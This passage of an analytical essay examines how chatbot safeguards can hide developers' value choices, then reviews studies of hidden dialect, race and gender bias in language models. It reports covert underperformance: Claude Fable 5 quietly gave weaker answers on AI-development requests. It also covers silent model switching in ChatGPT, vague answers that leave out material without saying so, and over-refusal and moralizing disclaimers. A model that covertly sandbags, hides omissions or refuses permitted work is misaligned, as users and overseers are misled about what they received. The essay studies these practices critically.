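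Musk's record also suggests that the direction of a chatbot's slant matters. In 2023 he called ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump "a serious concern", and two years later he was promising to change Grok's answers when he disliked them. He could fairly say that he had never hidden his aims, but hardly any of ChatGPT's critics had asked OpenAI only to admit its slant.

These are a few prominent people. A fair test would ask the same users about steering in both directions, with and without disclosure. The answer matters more as powerful people come to rely on chatbots. In October 2026, Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'*, citing Time magazine, reported that Trump was relying heavily on Grok in decisions about his presidency and that his close advisers were alarmed by how much weight he gave it.

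## 2024 to 2026: Refusals and disclaimers replaced by trained behaviour

xAI could shift Grok's answers overnight by editing a page of text that anyone could read. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were using training to replace many of the refusals and disclaimers that people had complained about since 2022. Users got more help and fewer lectures. They also got fewer signs that a rule had affected an answer, although some of the new methods told them more than a flat refusal had.

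### Rewarding the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method it calls safe-completions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the flaw in OpenAI's earlier approach, which trained models to judge whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. One earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about the battery and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It refused when the question began "Tell me how to light" the charge, although both versions asked for the same information.

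Safe-completions training judges the answer instead of the request. It has two stages:

1. OpenAI shows a reasoning model the safety rules for a type of request, collects its reasoning and answers, and discards the unsafe ones. It then trains the new model to produce the remaining ones without seeing the rules. The new model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with a reason and an alternative.
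2. The new model practises on more requests, and two reward models score each answer. The safety score *s* runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's rules to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*.

Under refusal training, the reward had depended on whether the model was right to refuse. With the new formula, a bare refusal to the pyrotechnics question might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a full answer 1 × 0 = 0. General guidance might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training would favour it. (These scores are invented.)

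GPT-5's actual answer opened with a statement that it couldn't give detailed instructions. It then referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and gave a checklist of questions for the supplier. The user could see that a rule applied and roughly what it excluded, which is more than o3's refusal showed.

The formula doesn't guarantee this openness, though. An answer can earn a high *h* either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and clear reasons for declining. An answer that already does much of what the user asked may gain little by also stating what it left out. For example, OpenAI's revised rules allow a broad overview of car thieves' methods but not detailed instructions, and a user who got the overview might not realise that the model had left out details because of a rule.

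The sliding safety score could also change political writing. If graders treated the harshest lines in a speech against immigration as borderline hate speech, a fierce speech might score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and a milder one 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model would learn to write the milder speech, and the user would have no refusal to post online. This example is hypothetical. Yuan and colleagues tested about 9,000 prompts on crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, and didn't report results for political speeches.

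For the most controlled comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On prompts about illegal behaviour, outside reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. GPT-5 beat o3 by a similar margin, but those models differ in many other ways.

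OpenAI's automatic graders found an even larger gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, of more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score and an answer that adds safety advice a higher one, so the reviewers' preferences are better evidence. Safe-completions also seemed to make failures less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The tests didn't measure whether users could tell when the model had left something out.

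### Training Claude to be even-handed

Anthropic has applied training more directly to politics. Since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that better match a written list of character traits. In November 2025 it published some of these traits, which are written as Claude's descriptions of itself. According to one, Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". According to another, it respects "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints".

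Some value choices on the list would be hard to detect from Claude's answers. Claude generally shares opinions, but not on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. It also shouldn't push people to challenge their own perspectives, though a good teacher might consider doing so the most useful thing a chatbot could do.

One of the traits rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", yet Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. The speech against immigration is meant to change people's minds, so whether the trait rules it out depends on what counts as "unduly".

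If training made Claude hold back a little in every political speech, its speeches for and against immigration would be equally weak, so Claude would pass a paired-prompt test. Testers could detect the restraint only by comparing Claude's speeches with speeches written by people or by another company's model.

Anthropic tested Claude's even-handedness with instructions to be balanced in the system prompt, so Claude's high scores don't show how much the character training contributed. Companies that build on Claude can set it up to express their own views, within Anthropic's usage policy.

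### The decline of the disclaimer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often chatbots warn that they aren't doctors. They put 500 common medical questions to 17 models, three times each. They counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and excluded advice to see a doctor.

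The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. These averages make the fall look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 figure seems to be a plain average of nine models, in which case Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, accounts for 6.4 of the 7.5 points. Most of the other models released that year had almost no disclaimers. OpenAI's models alone give a fairer comparison. Their rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4, 14.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and zero with GPT-4.5.

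Sharma and colleagues also tested medical images, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin images. A plain average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%, which would still be a large fall.

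Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why disclaimers disappeared, because developers don't publish enough about how they train their models. Models that read the images more accurately used fewer disclaimers, but newer models tend to be more accurate, so this may be weak evidence about the cause. The researchers tested the models through the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any warning that a company displays elsewhere in its app.

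They want disclaimers in every medical answer, since a fluent answer can be wrong and people may mistake it for a doctor's advice. But the old disclaimers were badly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of those about emergencies and only 0.3% of those about medication, such as whether two drugs were safe to take together.

OpenAI cut back on caveats more generally with GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026. The company said users had found the previous model overly cautious or "preachy", and that the new one refused less and toned down "moralizing preambles". The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the safety approach as "largely the same" as before. This suggests that OpenAI changed how the model answers more than the rules behind the answers, although users can also get help that the previous model refused to give.

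### Does tact reduce complaints?

An experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether people object less when a chatbot applies the same rule more gently. The researchers gave 480 people in the United States a series of mild requests, such as "How do vaccines work?" or a request for classic jokes, and asked them to imagine either an innocent or a malicious motive for each. Each participant then rated eight answers on scales from 1 to 7.

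Some answers were complete, and the others withheld something in one of four ways. One of these was "partial compliance", which Zheng and colleagues define as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and never mentions refusing.

| Type of answer | Average frustration | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Vague answer with no stated refusal | 3.41 | 4.41 |
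| Refusal that offers something related | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Bare refusal | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Explaining a refusal lowered frustration by only about half a point compared with a bare refusal. Both withhold the same information, so this difference is a fair measure of the effect of tact. The vague answer lowered frustration by 1.7 points. Some of that reduction must come from the information the answer did contain, and some may come from participants not noticing that anything was missing. The experiment can't separate these effects, but participants did rate the vague answers as far more compliant than any of the refusals.

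The transparency ratings are more worrying, because participants rated a deliberately vague answer as more transparent than a refusal with a reason. The overall difference was small and may be due to chance, but it was about half a point among people with an innocent motive, who would have the best grounds to complain about a refusal. People with a malicious motive rated the explained refusal slightly more transparent.

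This gives limited support to the idea that smoother methods reduce complaints without settling the disagreement about the rule. Zheng and colleagues measured frustration in role play, not actual complaints. Participants also couldn't compare a vague answer with a full answer to the same question, as someone with access to two chatbots could.

Their vague answers also differed from GPT-5's answer about pyrotechnics, which stated its limits. In the same study, nine models from 2025 or earlier rarely gave vague answers, and several reward models scored such answers below outright refusals. OpenAI's newer formula rewards partial answers, so models trained with it could behave differently. Other researchers want to change only how a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests a model refuses. Zheng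 and colleagues' results suggest that this would make users a little less frustrated and leave them aware of the rule.

### ChatGPT's silent switching

A developer can also send certain requests to a different model instead of retraining the original. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By late September, some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that its replies had changed.

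The clearest evidence came from telemetry, the technical data an app records about its own operation. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, published by a user called lex-au, describes an investigation posted on X on 27 September. The investigation found that ChatGPT was passing some messages to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

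The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". In a reply that Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley wrote that the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the switch was meant to handle these topics with extra care, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that Turley described routing more broadly than the earlier announcement had, which presented it as a safeguard for "acute distress".

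Subscribers were angry that they had picked one model and got another. A user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI had a serious reason for routing some conversations to a different model, since some involved people in distress and GPT-4o had a record of flattering its users. But this didn't explain why ChatGPT switched models without notifying users.

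Telling people "when asked" is weak disclosure, because they have to suspect that the model has switched before they know to ask. Each switch also applied to only one message, so someone who later asked which model was active might get an answer that was true of the current message but not of the one they meant.

OpenAI kept this policy when it changed the system a few days later. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI had improved GPT-5 Instant's responses to distress by 3 October and would route conversations involving distress to that model when users had chosen a non-reasoning model. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so subscribers could no longer choose it.

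The episode partly supports the claim that crude guardrails expose value choices. OpenAI had already announced the general plan, but users discovered that it was running and that it covered more than emergencies, because routing had left a trace in the app's data. If OpenAI had instead trained GPT-4o itself to answer emotional messages differently, users would have had no second model to find.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

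In June 2026, Anthropic tried a less visible method and reversed it within days. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the new model openly switched to a weaker one when it detected certain requests about biology or cybersecurity. But when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user.

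People learned about this limit from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card. They probably wouldn't have noticed it from the answers, because Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and a poor answer to a hard engineering question looks like an ordinary mistake.

Researchers objected within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and, according to a post quoted by WinBuzzer (2026), users would see this every time it happened.

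One argument for hiding such a limit is that people trying to evade the filter could use a visible notice as feedback, rewording their request until the notice stops appearing. But if the limit is hidden, people the filter flags by mistake may rely on a bad answer without knowing that a better one was available.

The notice also didn't settle the dispute about the rule. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while preventing others from doing the same, and making the switch visible didn't address that objection. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 still had a similar filter for some AI development work.

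This is strong evidence that a guardrail users don't notice can hide a value choice from the people it affects. But it also shows that people will argue about a choice they can't see in the answers if the developer writes it down. They learned of this one from a paragraph in the system card, rather than from a refusal or a stray word as in earlier disputes.

### What users see when a filter changes the model

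Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users see a notice when a filter sends their request to a less capable model, and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message. The filters also check files, web results and Claude's memory of earlier chats, so something the user never typed can trigger them.

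Software developers who use Claude directly have to turn on the switching themselves. Otherwise, Anthropic returns a refusal with a code identifying the filter that blocked the request. That code is more precise than the explanations ChatGPT users got in 2023, when the model made up reasons for refusing a poem.

OpenAI added similar notices to its coding tool, Codex, after it had started rerouting requests. In February 2026 it began sending some suspected cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line program showed users a notice of the switch at that point, and other versions were due to follow within days. Developers could also find the responding model's name in their request logs.

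These notices show that a filter acted, but not exactly where its boundary is. A student who gets one after asking a textbook biology question can still recognise the mistake and report it.

### The case for smoother methods

Crude guardrails also made many mistakes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared someone could use the model to develop a biological weapon. In August 2026 it retrained the filter on more detailed rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Users would see far fewer switches when asking about lab results or symptoms.

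Mistakes may have fallen by more than 85%, because the remaining switches include ones that Anthropic wants, such as those for virology and toxicology. Anthropic also knowingly blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The width of that margin is a value choice, and a more accurate filter would let Anthropic narrow it.

Better training can also settle some disputes. In 2023 ChatGPT refused to write an argument for fossil fuels, although OpenAI's guidelines said it should. That refusal was an error, so a model that writes the argument properly isn't hiding anything from the user. Concealment is a worry when the developer's preference remains but is harder to see, such as when the model has learned to tone down a speech.

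It would also be unfair to keep bad guardrails for the information they reveal. Someone with an urgent medical question gains nothing from a refusal that helps journalists discover a company's policy. Critics of smoother methods would be asking ordinary users to accept worse answers for the public's benefit, and most of those users would never benefit themselves.

Developers can be both helpful and open. GPT-5's answer on pyrotechnics gave some help and stated its limits, and Claude's label shows users which model replied, without lecturing them. Cases where the answer carries no notice are harder, because the user or a researcher then has to run a test.

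| Method | What the user sees | Test that could reveal the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that" | Send a mirror-image request |
| Stock disclaimer | The same phrase in many answers | Count the phrase across topics and model versions |
| Safe-completion that states its limits | Some help and a reason for stopping | Reword the request to find the boundary |
| Vague answer with no stated refusal | An answer that seems cooperative | Compare its details with another chatbot's answer |
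| Trained even-handedness | Balanced wording and few opinions | Run many paired prompts, then compare the strength of both sides with another company's model |
| Switching without a notice | Perhaps a change of tone | Send the same message with and without an emotional sentence, and check the app's data |
| Switching with a notice | A label naming the model | None to detect the switch; vary the request to find what triggers it |
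| Hidden weakening of answers | A poor answer that looks like a mistake | Compare scores on equally hard tasks inside and outside the restricted subject |

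## 2024 to 2026: Biases that remain in models that pass the obvious tests

A chatbot that has stopped refusing and lecturing may have lost the preference behind its refusals or only stopped showing it. The best experiments on this question study racial and gender stereotypes. Researchers can ask a model directly about a group, then test how it treats people from that group when the prompt doesn't name the group.

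If the model does well on the direct question but badly on the indirect test, either the developer may have tried to remove a bias that came from the training data and only partly succeeded, or people at the developer may have wanted the model to favour something and trained it to do so without any visible sign. Only the second is a hidden value choice, because a leftover bias is a failure to carry out a choice that the developer has usually announced.

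### Judging people by their dialect

Since 1960, sociolinguists have used the matched-guise technique to detect prejudices that people won't admit to. Participants listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a version from the American housing market, in which one person phoned the same landlords in standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. The caller got substantially fewer appointments in mostly white neighbourhoods when using either non-standard dialect.

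Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models. Their main test works like this:

1. Take 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be".
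3. Measure the probability that the model gives to various adjectives as the next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. For each adjective, average the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities across all the pairs.

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair would contribute ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. The two versions mean the same thing and the prompt contains no mention of race, so a consistent difference must come from the dialect.

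The researchers tested 12 versions of five models and also asked the models directly about African Americans. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues' *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the five strongest associations for each model.

| Model | Trained on human feedback | When the prompt named African Americans | When the prompt quoted African American English |
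|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | Dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | Dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | Lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | Suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues say that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in people, in studies going back to 1933. The comparison is loose because people in those studies picked the five words that best described a group, while the test of the models ranks words by how much more likely the dialect made them. That ranking produces a top five for every model, however small the differences are.

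Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In a second experiment, the models had to sentence a defendant who had committed first-degree murder to life or death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the time for speakers of standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist.

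A court is very unlikely to ask a chatbot for a verdict based on a tweet. Most of the evidence also comes from older models that the public never used as chatbots. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for only 12 of the 72 combinations of model version, setting and prompt in the death-penalty experiment. But the gap appeared in each of those two models, so it isn't limited to the older ones.

Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and text containing random noise to check whether the models were also reacting to informal or careless writing in general. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text could explain the results.

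### What human feedback changed

To isolate the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average rating of the top adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When the prompt quoted African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

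The gap between the answers about African Americans and the associations with the dialect grew from 1.37 points to 2.08, entirely because the answers became more positive. The associations changed by no more than chance could explain. According to the paper's abstract, such training can "exacerbate the discrepancy" between covert and overt stereotypes. This is accurate, but readers could easily think that training made the covert prejudice worse.

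The earlier version of the paper also said that human feedback was teaching models to "superficially conceal" their racism. The published version changed this to "superficially obscuring" it, which fits the evidence better. The results show only that training on one kind of question had little effect on answers to another, not that a model learned to hide anything.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognize open racism and train against it, but rarely think about dialect. Common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Training seems to have made ChatGPT repeat its disclaimer on unrelated subjects, but the training against racism did not carry over to dialect, perhaps because a tweet about a bad dream contains none of the words that raters had marked down.

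Human feedback may explain less of the flattering language than the comparison suggests. RoBERTa and T5, two older models trained without it, also produced mostly positive words about African Americans, such as "passionate" and "musical". Developers had filtered some of the training text, which may have removed a lot of open racism before any rater was involved.

This is evidence of a leftover bias. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted GPT-4 to associate a dialect with ignorance, but the company's choices about what raters should compare and which biases to test for may have let the problem survive. Hofmann and colleagues worry that developers and users will see better answers to direct questions and conclude that the problem is solved. That would unintentionally hide the bias about as well as deliberate concealment.

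### Dialect tests on newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small OpenAI model. All three had been through training meant to discourage racist answers. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness, first with one tweet shown at a time, then with both versions shown together.

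Even when the models rated the tweets separately, they gave the standard English versions better scores. The gap was widest for traits such as articulation, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and negligible for determination. A low score for articulation is weaker evidence of prejudice than a low score for intelligence, because some people use "articulate" to mean "close to standard English". But the models also rated the dialect versions as less intelligent and less polite.

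The bias mostly grew when the models saw both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's gaps widened by about 52% on average. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them, so a developer who tests one applicant at a time could get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the way customers use the product.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the bias worse when the tweets were shown side by side. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two teams tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked models about African Americans in general, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a tweet that the model had to rate. A model could describe African Americans as brilliant and still give a low score to a tweet labelled as African American English.

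The team then tried to reduce the bias by training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When Llama rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for half of the traits and grew for several others. In side-by-side ratings, it grew for eight of the 12 traits.

Abdullah and Orji found a similar prejudice in ten models whose weights anyone can download. They wrote each of 260 sentences in four kinds of English and measured how strongly the models linked each version with adjectives that matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English, and the associations were worst overall for Pidgin.

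The fourth variety, Nigerian Standard English, helps to separate race from prestige, because its speakers are also Nigerian but use it in educated, formal settings. The models favoured it over standard American English for tenants, but not in the closer relationships. Prestige therefore seems to matter as well as identity. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, but a language model generated them, so they may not reflect how Nigerians actually write.

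### Word associations in models that pass explicit tests

Dialect is a special case, because many developers may not have thought of it. Gender and race are the first things that anyone testing for bias would check, and GPT-4 did very well on the standard tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to determine which person was at fault, it gave the correct answer, that this couldn't be determined, 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly rejected statements like "women are bad at managing people".

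Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested GPT-4 and seven other models less directly. They based their word test on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with good and bad words. A model can't usefully take a timed test, so the researchers gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word.

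The score is the share of one label's words that fit the stereotype, plus the corresponding share for the other label, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl". Five of the seven subjects it labelled "boy" were sciences and five of the seven it labelled "girl" were arts or humanities, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

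Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They don't give a single average score, but their test statistic implies an average about 0.42 standard deviations above zero.

They also tested the models' decisions. For instance, they had GPT-4 invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then asked it who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. No single answer like this is wrong, since somebody has to lead each workshop, but an unbiased model should follow the stereotype about half the time. Judging by the researchers' figures, the models followed it in roughly 61% of decisions. GPT-4 was again more biased when it compared people than when it judged one person at a time.

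Models refused 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-list prompts. A user who got a refusal would at least know that the subject was sensitive, but the word-list answers came with no such warning. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to moderate its own answers, it largely failed to detect the bias.

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to make more biased decisions when it produced a more biased word list. A 1-point increase in the list's bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, enough to raise the chance from 50% to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list could have influenced the decision that followed. The researchers also designed the two tasks to match. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of how GPT-4 would judge real job applications.

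Another problem with the perfect score for "black" and "white" is that both words are also colours. English speakers talk of black moods and white lies without thinking about race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) investigated this using two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one from before and one from after Meta trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The two versions share their pre-training, so they are a better match than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

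| Type of prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the model agrees with a stereotype about "black" | 49.6% biased | 8.1% biased |
| Asks the model to pair "black" and "white" with good and bad words | 64.1% biased | 91.4% biased |

Random answers would give 50% on the pairing task, so training seems to have made the indirect bias much worse while almost removing the direct bias. Part of the increase may come from the trained model following instructions more consistently, which could make a mild tendency look stronger.

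When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's rate of biased pairings fell to 38.5%, slightly against the stereotype. When they stated that the words were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. The trained model was apparently reading "black" as a colour. They confirmed this in a smaller Llama by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a phrase about race, and the rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

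Sun and colleagues compare this to people who claim not to see race. In their view, the model's safety training takes effect only when it recognises that race is involved. A sceptic could fairly object that in the word lists the model paired "horrible" with the colour black, not with Black people. That objection doesn't apply to Bai and colleagues' hiring test, in which GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Either way, Llama's training worked only when the subject was obvious, much as GPT-3.5's had with dialect.

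These are also leftover biases. Meta trained Llama to reject racist statements and largely succeeded, so the indirect result goes against Meta's evident aim.

### What changes when a model reasons first

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test to see whether reasoning before answering reduces this kind of bias. It used 15 of the stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, and ran each 50 times with and without reasoning.

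| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four models were still clearly biased, so the original finding wasn't limited to models from 2023 and 2024. Reasoning cut the bias scores for GPT and Claude by more than two-thirds but barely changed them for the other two. The Claude result is more reliable than the GPT result because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Opus 4.1. For GPT, they had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

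Apsel and Jones then tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones. Reasoning didn't reduce the models' associations with these words, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it gives GPT and Claude a chance to apply what their developers taught them about stereotypes.

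Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the reasoning models may be less biased or may just get lower scores on this task. A model that works through a list of names and careers has a good chance of recognising a test for sexism, but it might miss the same issue in a long email about who should organise the office party.

Other recent tests give mixed results. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) hints at a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 97% when the group was named to 76% when it was hinted at, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further. But when these models guessed, their guesses were less stereotyped than those of the open models, so lower accuracy doesn't always mean more prejudice.

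*ImplicitBBQ* measured the models' accuracy on questions with a correct answer. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) scored their responses for bias and got the opposite result from most of these studies. The models' answers contained about 40% less bias when a question signalled a person's group only through a name than when it stated the group. This may be because names are an imperfect signal, so the models often didn't recognise the group. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest bias scores on both versions of the questions.

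Indirect tests don't always find more bias than direct ones. They seem to find the most when the model must choose between two groups, and less when it can answer freely or decline. Ranking job applicants also forces a choice, and companies want to use models for that. The results are therefore relevant to real uses, although a critic could object that the word lists create the problem by forcing a choice.

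### Does slanted help change people's minds?

None of the stereotype studies measured how the answers affected users. Researchers have studied such effects by giving people assistants built to be slanted. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Then 500 other people rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers took a survey about their own views.

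The assistant affected both the posts and the survey answers. The change in the posts is unsurprising, since people may accept a suggested sentence to save time. The change in the survey answers is more worrying, because the assistant didn't write them. However, the writers took the survey straight after the task, and it covered a single topic that many of them may not have had firm views about. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the effect would last or that it would be as strong on a topic such as abortion.

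*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested bias in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. Participants discussed political topics with a biased model before giving opinions and making decisions. The researchers argued that earlier studies had often used fixed text and impersonal or fictional tasks, which might have made people easier to sway because their own values weren't involved. They concluded that a biased model can influence political decisions.

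These experiments support the concern that a slant in fluent text could matter. But the researchers chose the slant deliberately, so the results don't show whether any company has added one.

A change in opinion also doesn't prove that people missed the slant. Someone can realise that an assistant is arguing for one side and still find the argument convincing. To test whether concealment matters, an experiment would have to compare participants who noticed the slant with those who didn't. If both groups changed their opinions equally, a label disclosing the slant would probably do little to protect people. Disclosure would be much more useful if only the people who missed the slant had changed their opinions.

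Zheng and colleagues' results for vague answers suggest that people miss things, but an omission is harder to spot than an argument for one side.

### Ten thousand people rate chatbots' politics

People seem to notice political slant better when asked to look for it. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and showed them to 10,007 Americans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants compared anonymised answers head to head and judged which way they leaned. Participants made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each.

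Both Democrats and Republicans rated almost every model as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Participants rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, little more than a year after Gemini became notorious for political bias.

This is the best evidence against the simplest form of the concealment claim. The participants largely agreed about the direction of the slant, even though they had no refusals or stock phrases to go on. The agreement between parties matters because Republicans might have called any mainstream answer left-wing, but Democrats had no obvious reason to.

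The slant was unusually easy to detect in this study, though, because participants could compare two answers and knew they were looking for it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax proposal gets only one answer and is probably thinking about the proposal rather than looking for slant. The study therefore does not show that ordinary users notice the slant, only that people can detect it under these conditions.

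Perceived slant is also a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. The researchers warn that people may see accurate information as political when it suits one party. A developer that aimed only for neutral ratings might make true answers vaguer.

Westwood and his colleagues also told the models to be neutral. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes their finding that the models then gave more ambivalent answers and that users saw less slant in them. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models again.

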